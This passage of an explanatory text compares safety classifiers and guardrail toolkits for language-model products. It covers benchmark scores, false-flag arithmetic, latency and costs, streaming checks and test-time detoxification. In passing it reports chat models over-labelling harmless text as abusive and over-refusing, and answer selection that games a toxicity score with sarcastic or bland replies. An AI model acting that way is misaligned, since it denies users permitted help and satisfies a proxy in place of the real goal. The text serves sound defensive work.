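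GLiGuard flags a prompt if its safety task classifies the prompt as "unsafe" or if any harm label has a probability of at least 0.5. Suppose the customer's message gets raw scores of 0.4 for "safe", 0.1 for "unsafe" and 0.6 for one of the harm labels. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.43 for "unsafe" and 0.65 for the harm label, so GLiGuard flags the message because of the harm label.

This extra rule catches more harm but also stops more harmless text. Zaratiana and colleagues measured its effect with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

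$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The rule raised the F1 score from 95.8% to 99.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, but lowered it from 73.0% to 69.0% on an OpenAI dataset with more borderline text.

The researchers also compared GLiGuard with much larger guard models. The table gives average F1 scores and the time for one check, which rises with the length of the text:

| Model | Parameters | Prompts | Answers | Answers on XSTest | Delay |
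|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7% | 82.7% | 74.3% | 26–73 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0% | 82.4% | 94.7% | not reported |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 89.4% | 69.3% | 63.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 423–486 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5% | 70.8% | 88.9% | not reported |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 85–314 ms |

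GLiGuard came close to the best models on average but did much worse than most of them on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous. The researchers say they still need to make it less sensitive to harmless trigger words. All these results come from Fastino Labs, which built GLiGuard.

Running a guard model costs little compared with generating answers. Checking every message and every answer in a product with a million messages a day means checking about 23 texts a second. In the same tests, one Nvidia A100 processor handled up to 19 texts a second with Qwen3Guard and up to 253 with GLiGuard, so Qwen3Guard would need at least two processors, and more at busy times. If each rents for $2 an hour, two cost $96 a day, or about a hundredth of a cent per message. A 300-token answer from Gemini 3.5 Flash costs about a quarter of a cent at Google's price.

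### Harm in specialized fields

General classifiers can miss harm that takes technical knowledge to recognize. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors.

To train and test a guard model for such cases, the researchers collected 2,646 terms from finance, medicine and law on Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests about each term, and three models from different companies labelled the results. The researchers kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category of harm, or agreed that it was harmless. They set aside 2,275 items for testing. Here are F1 scores on that test and average scores on public benchmarks:

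| Classifier | Specialized prompts | Specialized answers | Public prompts | Public answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% | 85.7% | 78.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% | 84.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3% | 9.3% | 68.4% | 58.0% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 14.1% | 2.6% | 48.1% | 30.7% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.5% | 0.6% | 36.7% | 33.4% |
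| Perspective | 0.3% | 0.6% | 32.3% | 14.5% |

With scores near zero, OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective are almost useless for this purpose, but that doesn't mean they fail at their own tasks. The test counts unqualified professional advice and misinformation as harmful, and OpenAI's categories include neither. OpenAI's endpoint scored 79.0% on a dataset OpenAI built around its own policy. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper about an earlier version of the endpoint, so the current one may do better.

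Some of the disagreement is about policy. One of the test's harmful requests asks how to make a risk-free profit by placing bets with several bookmakers. The researchers note that this isn't always illegal, although many betting sites forbid it. A guard model that passes the request may just use a narrower definition of harm.

ExpGuard also had an advantage because the same process produced its training data and the test. When the researchers left the specialized examples out of training, its score on specialized prompts fell to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's. Its score on answers hardly changed, at 92.0%, so its lead on answers must come from something else. Experts checked only the finance items, and the data is all in English. A bank would learn more about whether a guard model suits it by testing the model on a few hundred of its own customers' messages, labelled under its own policy.

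### Why most flags can be wrong

Test sets usually contain far more harmful text than a real product receives. Suppose that the bank handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.5% are harmful, and that its filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Let through | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |
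| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged messages are harmful. With $b$ for the share of all messages that are harmful, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of harmless messages that the filter flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The same filter would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 94% on a test set in which half of the messages are harmful, but its F1 score on the bank's messages is 46%. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how many customers a filter will wrongly stop.

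Small differences in the false-flag rate can add thousands of wrongly flagged messages for the bank. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports a classifier that is 97.7% accurate, missing 2.0% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flagging 2.7% of safe ones. With the same error rates on the bank's messages, it would catch 4,900 harmful messages and flag about 26,900 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter that approves 99–100% of harmless requests. For the bank, that could mean anywhere from zero to almost 10,000 wrongly flagged messages.

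If the bank blocks every flagged message, it will block nearly 10,000 harmless ones. If employees review each one for 30 seconds, they will need about 120 hours. A second, slower model can reduce the number they have to review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which small, fast models screen everything and large language models handle only the unclear cases. Suppose a larger model reads the 14,450 flagged messages, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. That leaves 4,275 harmful and 995 harmless messages, so 81% of the remaining flags are right and review takes 44 hours. The larger model also clears 225 harmful messages by mistake, which raises the total missed to 725.

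This calculation assumes that the larger model can correct the smaller one's mistakes. If both associate the same words with harm, the larger model will clear fewer of the harmless messages. General chat models can also be poor at identifying abuse. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many texts as abusive, possibly because their preference training had made them cautious.

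Language models can also help the reviewers by summarizing long conversations and drafting explanations that cite the policy, so that customers can appeal more easily.

### Rule toolkits

The bank needs software, such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, to connect its checks and decide what happens after each one. Developers use the toolkit's language, Colang, to specify how a conversation may go, which subjects the assistant should redirect, and which checks to run on messages and answers. The bank could write a rule that answers requests for investment tips with a fixed reply referring the customer to an adviser. Another toolkit, Guardrails AI, checks whether an answer fits a specified format and can repair it if it doesn't.

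Rules make a policy easy to inspect and change. But recognizing a request for investment tips still takes a classifier or a language model, so the rule is only as reliable as that step. False alarms also accumulate as checks are added. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, together they flag 4.9%, or about 48,800 of the bank's 995,000. Ramnauth and colleagues add that each layer can increase delay and annoy users.

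They also criticize the toolkits for judging messages and answers one at a time, because a conversation can gradually go wrong even if no single answer breaks a rule. Their own system adds a second model, called the observer, which follows the whole conversation and compares each proposed answer with written rules. It can block the answer, request a new one or redirect the conversation. The researchers have used the system for small talk, at-home autism therapy and calming conflicts in schools. They do not claim that it guarantees good behavior, because the observer can misread a social situation.

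### Streamed and long text

Many chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished answer comes too late to stop the user from reading the text. OpenAI's endpoint has this limitation because it returns scores for a streamed answer only after the model has finished.

The developer can check the whole answer before releasing it, or release it in pieces after checking each one. Checking a 400-token answer every 50 tokens would take eight checks, each covering all the text so far. At the speeds Zaratiana and colleagues measured, these would take about 3.4 seconds in total with Qwen3Guard and a quarter of a second with GLiGuard. If the answer is released in pieces, the user could still see the first part of one that becomes harmful later.

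Where the filter runs also affects the delay. *Persona Guardrail* set a target of less than 100 milliseconds per check. Models on OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not reliably meet it because of the time needed to send and process each request, so the paper used a self-hosted model with a median delay of 95 milliseconds.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a faster option for providers, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal vectors at every token. The main model has already computed those vectors, so the classifier added only 0.82–2.26% to the total response time of a 122-billion-parameter model. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the classifier's average F1 score on text prompts was 83.6%, which the researchers describe as close to that of separate guard models. An ordinary text API does not return internal vectors, so customers can benefit from such a classifier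 only if the provider installs it.

Long texts can hide a harmful passage among harmless ones. Ronchetti studied this with kNNGuard, which compares a text with 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples and classifies it by the closest matches. A developer can change the system's policy by changing the examples. One part of the system compares texts using the internal vectors of a small open model. This part ranked a random harmful text above a random harmless one 74% of the time on texts of up to 256 tokens, but only 55% of the time on texts of more than 1,000 tokens, little better than guessing. Adding long examples and scoring each text in sections raised the latter figure to 83%.

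Language coverage is also uneven. OpenAI says its current moderation model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, but its results table gives no figures for individual languages. Developers whose customers write in languages other than English need to test a filter in each one.

### Choosing among several answers

A developer can request several answers to the same prompt and show the one with the lowest toxicity score, instead of blocking a bad answer. OpenAI's API supports this by returning 13 moderation scores for each answer, which the developer needs to combine, for example by taking the highest. OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how much this method reduces harmful output.

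Suppose a model writes the flatmate an abusive note 20% of the time. If the developer requests four notes and the classifier is perfect, an abusive note gets through only when all four are abusive. The chance of that is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. But the developer pays for four times as much output. At $9 per million tokens, a chatbot that shows users 10 million tokens a month would cost $360 instead of $90.

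A blind spot in the classifier can make selection harmful. Suppose instead that 10% of the notes are openly abusive, 10% are sarcastic and 80% are civil. The sarcastic notes are full of thanks, so the classifier gives them the lowest scores of all. The developer then shows a sarcastic note whenever the sample contains one:

| Notes requested | Chance of showing open abuse | Chance of showing sarcasm |
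|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34% |
| 16 | near 0% | 81% |

Choosing the answer with the lowest toxicity score from several samples can over-optimize that score, as RLHF can, but without any training. A developer can reduce this by using the score only to discard answers above a threshold, then choosing the most useful of the rest. This also avoids favoring refusals and bland answers, which often have the lowest toxicity scores.

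### Test-time detoxification

Saglam and Kalogerias reduce toxicity by adjusting the model's input while it answers. Their method, TIDE, changes no weights and needs no gradients from the model. It does need a toxicity scorer, many extra runs of the model, and access to the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens).

Let $X$ be the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the answer that the model gives to them. TIDE adds small random changes $U_i$ to the embeddings, scores the new answers and estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

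$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of random changes and $\mu$ sets their size. TIDE then moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction and repeats this until the score falls below 0.5.

Here is an invented case with one token, two numbers in its vector and $\mu = 0.1$. The original answer scores 0.60:

| Random change $U$ | New score | Change in score ÷ $\mu$ | Multiplied by $U$ |
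|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.66 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6) |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.58 | −0.2 | (−0.1, −0.2) |
| Average | | | (0.25, −0.4) |

Toxicity seems to rise with the first number and fall with the second, so TIDE lowers the first and raises the second. It also limits how far the embeddings can move from the original prompt.

The share of 1,199 provocative prompts for which GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in three tries fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. The text became somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 4.13 to 5.53. RAD, a competing method that changes next-token probabilities, left 4.6% of prompts with a toxic continuation and raised perplexity to 7.21 at its strongest setting.

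The 0.3% figure makes TIDE look better than it is, because TIDE adjusts the prompt until Perspective, the scorer also used in the test, gives a score below 0.5. When the researchers tested with Detoxify instead, TIDE still produced less toxic text than its rivals at similar perplexity. It was slower, taking up to 9 seconds compared with about 1 second for RAD. The researchers tested it on base models with 20-token continuations, so a full chat answer could take much longer.

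TIDE treats the model as a black box, but most API customers cannot use it because it adjusts the prompt's embeddings and their interface accepts only text. When the researchers converted the adjusted embeddings back to text, they got exactly the original prompt, because the changes were too small to turn one token into another. Providers and people who run an open model themselves can use TIDE.

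### Filters compared with fine-tuning

For a developer who has the choice, external safeguards and preference-based fine-tuning differ in several practical ways:

| | External safeguards | Preference-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rules | Minutes for a limit or written rule, then testing | New comparisons, another training run and new safety tests |
| Running cost | A check on every message or answer | None with an open model; a provider may charge more for a tuned version |
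| Who sets the policy | The developer, or the endpoint's owner if the categories are fixed | Whoever instructs the judges, within any limits set by the provider |
| Typical failures | Misses unfamiliar harm and blocks harmless text | Over-refuses, or loses safety in later training |

Filters are better than fine-tuning for rules that change often or must take effect immediately. Unlike a tuned model, they also leave a record of which check stopped an answer. But a filter can only screen the answers the model writes. If the model never writes a tactful reply to a customer in distress, a filter can't supply one, while training can make such replies more common.

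Choi and colleagues describe guard models as a supplement to RLHF, and many companies use both. But they tested guard models alone, so their study provides no evidence about how much a guard adds to a well-trained model. Published rates for deployed models don't show this either, because they usually combine the effects of RLHF and the guard. A proper test would compare versions of the same product with neither safeguard, RLHF alone, a guard model alone, and both.

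The benefit of combining fine-tuning with an external filter depends on whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose fine-tuning reduces a model's rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 0.1%, and a filter catches 90% of harmful answers. If the filter works equally well on those that remain after fine-tuning, the final rate is 0.01%. But the remaining answers may be the hardest to recognize, such as bad financial advice in technical language. If the filter catches only half of them, the final rate is 0.05%.

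Fine-tuning that reduces harmful answers also makes a larger share of a filter's flags wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are harmful after fine-tuning. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 900 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. A developer who improves the model should therefore use new data to reset the filter's thresholds, or the filter may block far more harmless answers than harmful ones.
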